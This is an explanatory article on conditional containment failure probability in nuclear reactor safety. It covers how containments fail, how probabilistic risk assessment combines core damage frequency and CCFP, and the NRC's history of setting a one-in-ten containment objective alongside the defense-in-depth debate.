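# Conditional containment failure probability and the balance between preventing and mitigating accidents

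## Core damage, containment and how each is measured

The conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) of a nuclear reactor is the chance that, once an accident has damaged the core, the containment fails or radioactive material bypasses it. The containment is the sealed, pressure-resisting structure around the reactor, usually made of steel or reinforced concrete, and is the last barrier between the fuel and the outside world. CCFP measures mitigation (limiting the harm from an accident that has already begun), while core damage frequency measures prevention (stopping the accident from happening). In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted a CCFP of one in ten as a design objective for new plants. It is still disputed whether regulators should set a CCFP target at all or consider only how often a plant is likely to release radioactive material.

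### Why the fuel keeps heating after shutdown

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by driving control rods into the core, but the core keeps producing some heat. The engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains that the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, which the control rods cannot prevent. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives this heat as roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent after an hour and 1 percent after a day. For a reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts, that is about 70 megawatts at first and about 10 megawatts after a day. The heat then declines slowly and is still significant weeks later.

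Water has to carry that heat away continuously. In its safety documents for the UK version of the EPR, a large pressurized water reactor, EDF Energy gives only one route to a severe accident, a sustained loss of adequate core cooling. If the normal and emergency cooling systems both fail, the water level drops and exposes the top of the fuel, which heats up. The zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, known as cladding, then react with steam and produce hydrogen.

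Core damage is overheating of the fuel severe enough to release much of the radioactive material it holds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) applies the term from the moment severe fuel damage is expected across enough of the core to harm people off the site if the radioactive material escaped. The fuel need not have melted. Some engineering analyses use a cladding temperature of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) as the threshold.

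An accident meets the definition of core damage early, so operators may still restore power or pumping and halt it while the molten material is inside the steel reactor vessel. Containment failure is usually less likely in those cases. CCFP therefore depends on the odds of recovery as well as on the containment building. If two plants have the same building, the one whose crew is more likely to halt an accident after core damage will have the lower CCFP.

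### How containment fails

Three barriers normally hold the radioactive material in: the cladding, the reactor vessel with its cooling pipes, and the containment. In most meltdowns the cladding and then the vessel or pipes give way, leaving only the containment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five American plants, reports that keeping the containment intact can change the source term (the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive release) by orders of magnitude.

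Containment failure has no universally accepted definition. The five-plant study counted a containment as failed once it leaked radioactive material at a substantial rate. This could happen without the building bursting, through a torn steel liner, a leak where a pipe passes through the wall, or a valve that failed to close.

Overpressure is the slowest of the main routes to containment failure. Decay heat boils water, and the steam raises the pressure inside. Plants have sprays, coolers, pools of water or beds of ice to condense the steam, so steam becomes the main problem only when those stop working. Gases that do not condense are harder to deal with. If the core melts through the vessel and attacks the concrete below, it generates carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. These add to the hydrogen already present, and they raise the pressure faster in a small containment than in a large one.

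Hydrogen can also burn, which raises the pressure very quickly. The danger depends on the containment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged that the large containments at Surry in Virginia and Zion in Illinois could survive rapid burning, and that Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania was safe from it because its operators fill the containment with nitrogen. Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi were vulnerable. Grand Gulf relies on igniters to burn off hydrogen before much of it collects, and these do not work in a blackout. At Sequoyah, restoring electric power may save the core but can also ignite the hydrogen.

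The molten core can also breach containment by direct contact. Debris that pours out of the vessel can spread across the floor and melt through a steel containment wall, or it can eat downward through the basemat, the concrete slab under the building. Basemat failure has minor consequences compared with a failure above ground. If the vessel breaks while still at high pressure, it can spray molten material into the containment air and heat it suddenly. For Surry, the analysts estimated about a 30 percent chance of containment failure in an extreme version of this event, and a few percent or less in the milder versions, which they thought much more likely.

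Containment bypass is a path by which radioactive material reaches the environment while the containment structure is intact, so a thicker wall would not prevent it. Some pipes connect the high-pressure reactor system to low-pressure equipment outside the containment, with valves to keep the two apart. If the valves fail, the low-pressure piping can burst outside the building. Another path runs through the steam generators, where thin tubes separate the reactor's own water from the water that makes steam for the turbine. When a tube breaks, radioactive material can cross over and escape through relief valves on the steam line. Hot gases from a damaged core may also overheat the tubes until they rupture. At Surry, bypass was somewhat more likely than early failure of the building under the loads of the accident.

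The timing of a containment failure matters nearly as much as the route by which radioactive material escapes. While the containment holds, sprays and natural settling remove radioactive particles from the air inside, and people outside have time to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines a failure as early if it comes before people within one mile of the site boundary can evacuate, and as late if it leaves time to evacuate those between one and ten miles away.

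### From accident sequences to frequencies

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure these probabilities by counting accidents, so they calculate them with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that traces accident sequences and estimates their frequencies and consequences. The model starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of grid power, and branches at each system or human action that might succeed or fail. Every path through the branches is one accident sequence, and a full model has thousands.

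Probabilistic safety assessment has three levels. Level 1 stops at core damage. Level 2 follows the damaged core through the vessel and the containment to estimate the size and timing of a release, and Level 3 estimates the harm to health and property. In EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the EPR, the core damage states at the end of Level 1 become the starting events of Level 2. Level 1 measures prevention, and CCFP is calculated from the results of Level 2.

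A frequency in a PRA is an average number of events per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answers to common questions about PRA give the example of a plant that loses grid power with a frequency of 0.05 per year. These losses occur 20 years apart on average, but not at regular intervals. For core damage, the average gap may be 100,000 years, a theoretical quantity used to calculate the chance of an accident over a given period.

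These frequencies are also uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and regulators usually work with the mean of the range. In one illustration from the same source, analysts give a 5 percent chance that a plant's true core damage frequency is below 1 in a million per year and a 5 percent chance that it is above 100 in a million. The median is 10 in a million, but the high values raise the mean to 27 in a million.

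Core damage frequency (CDF) is the calculated number of core damage events per reactor per year. Large release frequency (LRF) is the calculated number of large radioactive releases per reactor per year, regardless of when they occur during the accident. Large early release frequency (LERF) counts only large releases that occur before people nearby can effectively evacuate. The NRC uses LERF in decisions about operating reactors and LRF for new ones. As of 2013, its commissioners had not approved a formal definition of a "large" release.

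CCFP connects the measure of core damage to the measure of releases. Suppose the PRA contains accident sequences numbered *i*, each with a frequency $f_i$ of reaching core damage and a probability $c_i$ that containment then fails to keep the material in. Then

$$\text{CDF}=\sum_i f_i \qquad \text{release frequency}=\sum_i f_i\,c_i \qquad \text{CCFP}=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,c_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

CCFP is a probability and has no unit, since the "per year" cancels. It is the average of the $c_i$, weighted by the frequency of each sequence.

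### A worked example

A hypothetical plant has only two accident sequences. In sequence A, the core overheats inside a closed containment, which fails one time in twenty. In sequence B, a pipe breaks outside the building and the leak bypasses the containment, but operators close it off in time in half of the cases.

| | Core damage events per year (*f*) | Probability that containment fails (*c*) | Releases per year (*f* × *c*) |
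|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 9 in a million | 0.05 | 4.5 in 10 million |
| Sequence B (bypass) | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 5 in 10 million |
| Whole plant | 1 in 100,000 (CDF) | 0.095 (CCFP) | 9.5 in 10 million |

The CCFP is 0.095, well below 0.275, the plain average of 0.05 and 0.5, because nine out of ten core damage events belong to sequence A. But B accounts for more than half of the releases with only a tenth of the core damage. An engineer could not tell from the 0.095 alone that the best place to look for improvement is a set of valves.

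The result also depends on which failures are counted. The example counts every release alike. In the five-plant study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of early containment failure at Surry and Zion at about 1 percent, excluding bypass, but it expected about 20 percent of core meltdown sequences at those plants to end eventually in delayed failure or basemat melt-through. The same building could therefore have a CCFP of roughly 1 percent or more than 20 percent, so a CCFP target means little until someone specifies which failures count.

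Comparing these shares between plants can be misleading, as that study warned. Bypass made up a much smaller share of the outcomes at Zion than at Surry, largely because other kinds of core damage were more frequent at Zion. In absolute frequency, the two containments performed about equally well. A change in prevention at a single plant can shift the share in the same way.

### Two layers of protection

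Release frequency is CDF multiplied by CCFP, so quite different plants can have the same one. Suppose core damage at plant Y is ten times rarer than at the plant in the example, X, at 1 in a million per year, but Y's containment fails in 95 percent of cases. Y would then have 9.5 releases in 10 million years of operation, the same as X. The containment prevents a release in about 90 percent of core damage accidents at X, but in only 5 percent at Y.

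Something close to this turned up among real reactors. Three of the plants in the five-plant study were pressurized water reactors, which keep the water around the core liquid and make steam in a separate loop. Early containment failure, again without bypass, had a probability of about 1 percent at Surry and Zion and 12 percent at Sequoyah. The other two, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, were boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel itself, and there the figures were about 56 and 50 percent. All the same, the absolute frequency of early failure or bypass was similar for the two types, because the analysts calculated a lower CDF for the boiling water reactors. (The match is one of frequency and not of harm. Boiling water reactors have a large pool of water that can trap much of the radioactive material even after the containment has failed, provided the material passes through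 it.)

Whether X and Y are equally acceptable depends on what you think the containment is for. An old answer is defense in depth, the principle of using successive layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The term has had several meanings in nuclear regulation, including the three physical barriers and the use of duplicate equipment, but the relevant one here has two layers, prevention and mitigation. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh traces this meaning to a 1956 letter to Congress from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. The AEC explained that designers should identify the possible accidents, make them acceptably improbable, and then protect the public by containment and distance in case one happened anyway.

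The word "anyway" implies that the containment is there partly for the accident that prevention was supposed to rule out, so a low CDF is no reason to do without it. The letter gave no numbers for either layer, and in 1956 nobody had the methods to calculate them. PRA later supplied the numbers, which raised the question of whether containment needs its own target. Regulators could limit the release frequency alone, which would treat X and Y as equals, or they could require a minimum from each layer, which Y would fail.

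## The case for a separate containment target, and how the NRC adopted one in ten

In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert committee that advises the NRC, proposed a minimum for each layer. The NRC had promised an explicit policy on how safe a plant should be after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania eighteen months earlier. The committee published its trial version as NUREG-0739. According to Nourbakhsh, in the NRC's history of its safety goals, the committee proposed limits on the risk to individuals and to society, and on several "hazard states" inside the reactor. For large-scale melting of the fuel, the goal was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Another limit applied to a large release off the site, assuming that the fuel had already melted, and was in effect a CCFP target. Each limit consisted of two numbers,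 a goal and a higher value beyond which the NRC should not accept the plant.

### Why the committee wanted both limits

The alternative was to require a lower melt frequency, but the committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate one much below 1 in 10,000 per year with very high confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can cause several failures together. A PRA often produces very small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, such as the loss of the grid, then the first diesel generator, then the second. An earthquake can break both generators at once, and a saboteur would deliberately disable both. Records of ordinary equipment failures are little help in estimating the probability of either event.

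A containment limit protects people against an error in the estimate of core damage frequency. Plants X and Y in the earlier example had the same estimated release frequency, but X's containment failed in about 10 percent of core damage accidents and Y's in 95 percent. Suppose the analysts at both plants overlooked an earthquake that would damage the core once in 10,000 years on average. If the containments fail in the same percentages of accidents as before, the true release frequency is about 10 in a million per year at X and 96 in a million at Y.

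But the containments might not keep the same odds of failure. An earthquake that cuts off cooling to the core may also cut power to the sprays and igniters that protect the containment, and X's containment would then be more likely to fail than the calculated 10 percent. The committee's argument is most convincing for accidents in which the containment does not depend on the equipment that has already failed.

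A recent partial failure of the control rods to shut down Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama supported the committee's doubts about calculated reliability. David Okrent, a University of California engineer who chaired the ACRS subcommittee working on the numerical goals, discussed the failure in *New Trends in Safety Design and Analysis* (1980). He wrote that the rapid shutdown system was probably the one engineers had studied most with probabilistic methods, and that the industry had argued for years that it was far more reliable than the NRC's staff and the ACRS would concede. Engineers had long known that a fault in the discharge volume, which receives the water displaced when the rods are driven in, could disable many rods together. The Reactor Safety Study (1975), the first full PRA of American reactors, had considered this fault and mistakenly dismissed it as very improbable.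 No one examined the discharge systems at existing plants closely until after the event, when they turned out to have many serious deficiencies.

Okrent concluded that the failure "must give pause" to anyone who accepts a claim of high reliability based solely on probabilistic analysis. He recommended measures both to prevent serious accidents and to limit their consequences, where these were practical and brought a significant benefit. Browns Ferry was one event in one system and did not damage the core, but it involved the kind of error the committee feared, because the analysts had identified the failure and misjudged its probability.

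The Reactor Safety Study also shows how wide the uncertainty was. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, give the study's best estimate of the core melt frequency as 1 in 20,000 per year and its value at 95 percent confidence as 1 in 2,500. At that confidence level, an analyst could not have shown that the goal of 1 in 10,000 was met, let alone a much lower one.

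Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, gave a different reason for regulators to pay particular attention to containment. A meltdown destroys the owner's investment, so Starr expected the owner's financial interest to demand a good deal of prevention, often more than public safety required. That interest is much weaker for equipment that protects the public but not the plant. Starr therefore wanted the NRC to set design criteria for such protections, and gave remote siting and containment as the examples. This argument does not depend on errors in the PRA, and it would hold even if every frequency were exactly right. (It supports regulating containment, though, and does not tell the regulator what number to choose.)

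The industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, disagreed in 1981 and proposed a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per year with no containment limit. It claimed that this would, among other advantages, prevent undue emphasis on mitigation.

### From a release guideline to one chance in ten

The commissioners at first set a numerical objective only for prevention. Their 1983 trial policy included an objective of 1 in 10,000 per year for a large-scale core melt but endorsed containment only in general terms. ACRS (1983) objected in a letter that August. The NRC's staff had told the committee that containment performance was too uncertain for an objective to be meaningful. The committee found it "strange" that the staff considered the progress of a large core melt so much less uncertain. It wanted a containment objective "as an indication of the need for mitigation", to match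 the one for prevention.

The staff had some grounds for the distinction, because analysts could estimate the frequency of core damage partly from records of failed pumps and valves but had almost no experience of what a melting core does to a containment. The committee argued that the commissioners had already accepted one very uncertain number for emphasis and could accept another for the same reason.

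The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its final safety goal policy in August 1986. The commissioners dropped the core melt objective and kept two about health. The first was that, for an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The second set the same percentage for cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The commissioners also proposed, for the staff to examine, a guideline that the mean frequency of a large release should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had recommended the same figure in April as a guideline on containment performance.

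The commissioners linked the guideline to defense in depth and to "reliable performance of containment" systems. But plant Y would meet the guideline despite its unreliable containment, because its release frequency is just under 1 in a million per year.

On 13 May 1987 the ACRS proposed putting the policy into practice through four levels of goals. The first three were the commissioners' general statements about safety, the health objectives and the large-release guideline. The fourth contained separate objectives for prevention, mitigation and the quality of operation. For prevention, the committee repeated its objective of a mean core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year for all but a few existing plants. For mitigation, it recommended, "as a minimum", "less than one chance in ten" of a large release over the entire family of core melt scenarios. It gave no number for the quality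 of operation.

"Entire family" means the objective applies to the weighted average over all sequences, so a design may include a rare sequence in which the containment usually fails. The committee also warned against deriving the containment objective by dividing the large-release guideline by the core melt frequency, because operators may still stop a core melt before it challenges the containment.

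The NRC had a much stronger case for setting some limit on containment failure than for setting it at exactly 0.1. Five years earlier, Solomon and Nelson had compared about 90 proposed safety criteria, found little agreement among them, and called the process of choosing such criteria "highly subjective". Equally plausible arguments supported proposals that differed by orders of magnitude, and identical numbers sometimes had quite different justifications.

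### What the commissioners approved in June 1990

By 1990 the question had become practical, because reactor companies wanted the NRC to approve a new generation of designs. These were "evolutionary" reactors, improved versions of the existing water-cooled plants. James Taylor (1990), in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, set out for the commissioners what the companies had promised. Taylor was the NRC's executive director for operations. General Electric had committed itself to three numbers for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR):

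- a mean core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year;
- a radiation dose above 25 rem half a mile from the reactor less than once in a million years;
- a containment failure probability below one in ten, "weighted over credible core damage sequences".

Combustion Engineering had proposed similar goals for System 80+, its pressurized water design.

The staff asked the commissioners to approve a CCFP of 0.1 for evaluating these designs, with a fixed engineering criterion as an alternative. In *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor Certification Issues* (1990), a letter of 26 April, the ACRS supported its earlier figure of 0.1, but only as guidance for the staff in writing requirements for applicants. Passing the number on to the applicants would not be enough, because the definition of CCFP was "too imprecise". Two members, Harold Lewis and James Carroll, thought the full list of proposals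 lacked a theme. They also objected that the staff was already using a core damage target, a large-accident target and a "so-called conditional containment-failure probability", none of which the commissioners had approved. They believed the commissioners' safety goals were meant to be the final statement of how safe is safe enough, and that the staff was adding stricter goals of its own.

The commissioners replied in two memoranda. On 15 June the Commission's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1990), told the staff in *SECY-89-102* that the commissioners had "no objection" to a CCFP objective of 0.1 for the evolutionary designs. The staff could divide the large-release guideline into separate objectives for core damage and containment, as guidance on "minimum" acceptance criteria for prevention and mitigation. The commissioners required that the containment objective not be so strict that it became,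 in effect, a new large-release guideline, and that it not discourage further prevention. If an applicant proposed a workable engineering criterion that achieved the same thing, the staff should accept it instead. No one was to impose the divided objectives as requirements.

The worry about prevention arises because the CCFP can rise when core damage becomes rarer. At plant X, sequence A causes 9 core damage events in a million years, and the bypass sequence causes 1. Containment usually holds in sequence A. If engineers reduce the 9 events to 1, total core damage events fall from 10 to 2 in a million years, and releases fall from 0.95 to 0.55. Yet the CCFP rises from 0.095 to 0.275, because the bypass sequence now accounts for half of the core damage. A regulator who strictly enforced a limit of 0.1 would therefore reject the change, even though it makes releases less frequent.

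Eleven days later, Chilk (1990), in *SECY-90-16*, passed on the commissioners' decisions about the evolutionary designs. They agreed unanimously to use a CCFP of 0.1 as a basis for regulatory guidance, and repeated that it was not a requirement in itself. They also approved the large-release guideline of 1 in 1,000,000 per year. But they voted four to one to reject a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 for the new designs and keep 1 in 10,000. The majority welcomed the companies' stricter goal but did not think the NRC should turn an industry objective into a basis for new requirements. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers would have let the staff use the stricter figure as an expected design target.

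### The numbers do not multiply

General Electric's numbers fitted together, and the commissioners' did not.

| | Core damage per year | CCFP | Product, per year | Release limit, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS letter, May 1987 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| General Electric's goals for the ABWR | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Commission memoranda, June 1990 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

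A plant that barely met the commissioners' two objectives could release radioactive material ten times as often as the guideline allowed. The ACRS proposal had the same gap. The committee's remark about accidents that operators stop in time does not close it, because the one-in-ten chance of containment failure already applied to all core melts, including those that operators stopped.

One way to reconcile the figures is to treat each as a separate requirement, so that a plant has to meet all three. A design with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 would then need a CCFP of 0.01, and a design with a CCFP of 0.1 would need a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. The companies were already aiming for the second combination, so the conflict had little practical effect on the new designs.

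The other way is to say that only some containment failures produce a "large" release. If $s$ is the share that do, then

$$\text{LRF}=\text{CDF}\times\text{CCFP}\times s$$

and the June 1990 figures agree if $s$ is no more than one in ten. Nobody could test this, because the commissioners had not agreed on what a large release was. They asked the staff for a definition.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff spent three years trying to define a "large" release by identifying the smallest one that could kill someone promptly at a representative site. In 1993, according to the NRC's history, they concluded that a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives under any definition of "large". They gave up and proposed relying on core damage frequency (CDF) and conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) instead, and the commissioners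 ended the search for a definition in June.

The ACRS had supported this in a letter of 22 April 1993, its clearest defense of the two targets. The committee argued that a definition of a large release would either replace the existing safety goals or, if it agreed with the health objectives, be redundant. It considered a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 and a CCFP of no more than 0.1 easy to understand and an adequate substitute for the health objectives. These targets also set a numerical limit for each of the two basic parts of defense in depth. The committee hoped that this would prevent a plant from ending up "with great core protection but marginal containment performance", a description that fits Plant Y.

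### How large early release frequency took the same value

The product of the two objectives, 1 in 100,000 per year, soon became a limit itself. In 1995 EPRI introduced large early release frequency (LERF) in a guide for utilities that wanted to use their PRAs in dealings with the NRC. The NRC's staff adopted the measure in 1997 in draft guidance on changes to the licensing terms of operating plants. Under the draft, a plant with a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year or a LERF above 1 in 100,000 per year could propose only changes that did not raise that frequency.

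The staff derived the second number by using existing PRA results to estimate how rare large early releases had to be for a plant to meet the health objective on prompt deaths, not by multiplying the first number by 0.1. In later guidance, that objective corresponds to an individual risk of 5 in 10 million per year. Dividing this by a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per year gives 0.05, so a plant at the LERF limit meets the objective if a person living nearby has, on average, less than a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly when a large early release happens.

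This gives one in ten some support that it lacked in 1987. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, the health objective permits about a one-in-ten chance that core damage leads to a large early release. NRC (1998) accordingly described LERF as a containment performance guideline derived from the health objectives. But if core damage is ten times rarer, at 1 in 100,000, the plant satisfies the LERF limit even if every core damage accident ends in a large early release. The limit can therefore stand in for a containment target at a plant where core damage is relatively frequent, but it allows weaker containment performance as prevention improves. LERF also leaves out late failures, which a CCFP may count.

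In August 1996, three years after defending CDF and CCFP, the ACRS supported the new measure. It wrote that criteria based on CDF and LERF would focus more sharply on safety issues at individual plants and could provide assurance that the plants met the health objectives.

### Where the NRC applied one in ten

Apart from the reviews of the ABWR and System 80+, the figure had two notable uses, both at existing plants.

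The first was to settle a technical dispute about direct containment heating, which happens when a reactor vessel breaks at high pressure and sprays out molten core material. In *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (1996), Pilch, Allen and Klamerus of Sandia National Laboratories, working under contract to the NRC, considered the issue resolved for a plant if the event had a CCFP below 0.1.

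They calculated that probability by comparing loads with strength. The load is the peak pressure that the event would produce. It is uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how much fuel would be molten when the vessel broke or how much of the zirconium would already have reacted with steam. The analysts therefore described it with a probability distribution. They took the strength from each plant's fragility curve, which gives the probability that its containment has failed by the time the pressure reaches a given value. If $g(p)$ is the probability density of the peak pressure $p$ and $F(p)$ is the fragility curve, then

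$$\text{CCFP}=\int_0^\infty g(p)\,F(p)\,dp$$

The result is close to zero when the highest plausible pressure is well below the lowest pressure at which the containment might fail. It grows as the two distributions overlap more.

The analysts ran four scenarios for each plant, each beginning with a small leak in the reactor's cooling system. In some, the operators pumped water back in and raised the pressure again before the vessel broke. A plant passed at the first stage if its CCFP was below 0.01. Otherwise, the analysts would refine the pressure calculation, or estimate how likely the vessel was to be at high pressure when it broke, and compare the new result with the final limit of 0.1.

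No plant needed the second stage, because all 41 Westinghouse plants with large dry containments, or with containments kept below atmospheric pressure, had a containment failure probability below 0.01. In earlier studies of Zion and Surry, the load and strength distributions had not overlapped. The five-plant study, by contrast, had put the probability of failure at Surry at 30 percent for an extreme version of the event. Much of the reduction came from experiments at Sandia and Argonne National Laboratories, where researchers built scale models of the spaces under and around the reactors at Zion and Surry. The analysts left Westinghouse plants with ice condensers, and plants by other manufacturers, to separate reports.

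The 0.1 value had a narrower meaning here than in the 1990 memoranda, because Pilch, Allen and Klamerus calculated the chance of failure from only one cause in a few chosen scenarios. Their results exclude bypass, hydrogen burning in other accidents and slow overpressure, so a plant could pass with a CCFP below 0.01 and still have a whole-plant CCFP above 0.1. The low results still show that one feared route to early failure contributes little at these plants. They also resolve part of the staff's 1983 objection, since ten years of experiments had made at least one containment question tractable.

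The second use was in cost-benefit analysis. To order a safety improvement at a licensed plant beyond what adequate protection requires, the NRC must normally show a substantial gain in safety at a justified cost. Under guidelines from 1995, the staff first considers how much the proposal would reduce the core damage frequency. It then considers the conditional probability of early containment failure or bypass, and gives the proposal more emphasis if this is above 0.1. The same reduction in core damage frequency therefore gets more weight at a plant with a weak containment. Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, for example, were far above the threshold in the five-plant study.

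This use avoids the problem that troubled the commissioners in 1990. A high CCFP only makes the NRC more willing to consider improvements, including those in prevention. The staff does not reject a plant because its CCFP is high, and the owner is not penalized for preventing accidents that the containment would have handled well.

### What happens once a new plant loads fuel

The NRC used large release frequency (LRF) and conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) to review new designs and license applications, but operating plants use large early release frequency (LERF), so a new plant has to switch at some point. In a 2012 paper, SECY-12-0081, the NRC staff recommended making the switch at or before the first loading of fuel. The commissioners agreed that October. *Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook, records their decision to "discontinue regulatory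 use" of LRF and CCFP after the switch.

For some new designs, this removes the numerical limit on containment almost entirely. Suppose the NRC approves a reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year and a CCFP of 0.1. Its LERF can be at most 1 in 100 million per year. Once the reactor loads fuel, the LERF guideline is 1 in 100,000 per year, which the reactor could not exceed even if its containment failed early in every core damage accident.

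Members of the committee had raised a similar point about core damage at a meeting in March, recorded in the ACRS's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2012). Donald Dube of the NRC's staff gave the example of the ESBWR, a General Electric design with a calculated core damage frequency of about 1 in 100 million per year from faults inside the plant. Dube said that a doubling of this frequency would cause little concern. Committee member Said Abdel-Khalik asked about a hundredfold increase. Dube replied that it would cause concern but would still be within the numerical guidelines. The chairman, John Stetkar, pointed out that even a 10,000-fold increase would be within them.

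Dube answered that a small increase in risk is "necessary but not sufficient" for approval. A hundredfold increase would probably mean that important equipment was performing worse or out of service, and the staff would also look for a loss of defense in depth. So the NRC still has grounds to refuse a change that weakens the containment of a very low-risk plant, but those grounds are the staff's judgment about defense in depth. The ACRS had proposed separate numbers in 1980 so that the balance between prevention and mitigation would have a measurable minimum.

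Nourbakhsh's history, which runs to 2025, records no later decision to restore CCFP after fuel loading and no change to the safety goal policy since 1986. The staff proposed in 2000 to replace the large-release guideline with the CDF and LERF limits. The commissioners at first agreed, but in 2001 they declined to issue the revised text, so the old guideline of 1 in 1,000,000 is still in the policy. For water-cooled designs with passive safety systems, the commissioners supplemented CCFP in 1993 with a criterion that the containment stay leak-tight for about 24 hours. For advanced reactors without water cooling, the NRC in 2020 endorsed a method in which designers compare the frequency of each group of accident sequences with the dose at the site boundary, and also assess defense in depth.

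In 2026 the NRC proposed a larger revision that would modernize Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, under which it licenses power reactors. Power Magazine counted 17 measures, including changes to siting and emergency preparedness and more use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive rules. In 1990 the commissioners chose to keep the one-in-ten objective out of the regulations, so amending Parts 50 and 52 would not by itself abolish it. But the executive order behind the revision, issued in May 2025, also directed the NRC to revise its guidance.

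## The case for judging a reactor by its total risk

Plants X and Y in the earlier example release radioactive material equally often. If the releases are about the same size and the calculations are right, people living nearby face the same danger from either plant, even though Y's containment is far less reliable. On one view of regulation, the two plants are therefore equally acceptable. The NRC's job is to protect the public, so it should limit the harm a reactor may do and let the designer meet that limit through prevention, mitigation or any mix of the two.

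The argument is largely about cost. Because release frequency is CDF multiplied by CCFP, halving either one halves the release frequency. At one hypothetical plant, another emergency generator would halve the CDF for $20 million, while a stronger containment would halve the CCFP for $100 million. If the NRC insists on the containment, the owner pays five times as much for the same reduction and can't spend the extra $80 million on anything else that might protect people. At a plant that already has plenty of generators, the stronger containment might be the cheaper way to reduce releases, and a rule that favored prevention would waste money too.

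Distance from people also protects them. At a meeting on defense in depth, transcribed in the NRC's *ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000), Bob Budnitz, a consultant and former director of the NRC's research office, pointed out that a dangerous reactor 100 miles from its nearest neighbor would cause no deaths off the site. He said different mixes of protection could in principle achieve the same result. He thought the NRC might therefore require different engineering for two identical facilities, one in a remote area and one in New York City. Thomas Kress, an ACRS member who co-chaired the meeting, replied that it probably would not.

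The cheapest design for the owner may not be the cheapest for the public. Dana Powers, another ACRS member, told the commissioners in the NRC's *Commission Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2002) that a buyer wants to invest heavily in prevention "because you'd just as soon not lose your plant". Designers were wondering whether the commissioners would accept this if it meant less mitigation. Chauncey Starr had used the owner's interest in saving the plant to argue that regulators should concentrate on containment. A supporter of the total-risk view can answer that saving the plant is a real benefit, so owners may favor prevention as long as the plant meets the limit on harm.

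Release frequency is only a substitute for harm. A fuller measure multiplies the frequency of each kind of release, $f_j$, by the harm it would do, $h_j$, and adds the results:

$$\text{total risk}=\sum_j f_j\,h_j$$

Kress wanted the NRC's criteria to cover releases of every size, contaminated land and the total number of deaths, as well as CDF and LERF. He proposed using money as the common unit and setting a limit on how often an accident could acceptably happen, based on its cost. The limit could be stricter for very large accidents if the public was especially averse to them. X and Y might differ by this measure after all, for instance if Y's containment failed earlier and released more material.

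The NRC's proposed Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, moved toward judging reactors by their total risk. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), applicants would have to propose a comprehensive measure of risk, or a substitute for one, and show that their design complied with it. The NRC had previously used such measures to inform its decisions but had not formally required them.

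### Rationalists and structuralists

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had proposed a containment limit in 1980. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth. These appeals had held up changes that risk analysis supported, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems.

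The committee attached a paper by J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, who divided opinion on defense in depth into two schools. For a structuralist, defense in depth is built into the regulations and the plants that comply with them. Engineers arrive at it by repeatedly asking what would happen if a given barrier or safety feature failed. On this view, a plant must have a containment and an emergency plan no matter how unlikely anyone is to need them. The four agreed that American practice had followed this model and that it had served safety well. But it had also imposed excessive burdens, and engineers following it had missed some important accidents until they began using PRA. One of these was a burst pipe outside the containment, like sequence B in the earlier example.

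In the rationalist approach, the regulator sets limits on quantities such as CDF, LERF and the risk to health, and the designer uses a PRA to show that the plant meets them. Engineers then look for what the analysis omits or leaves uncertain, and add protection to compensate. On this view, defense in depth consists of that added protection, so a plant needs less of it where the analysis is more certain.

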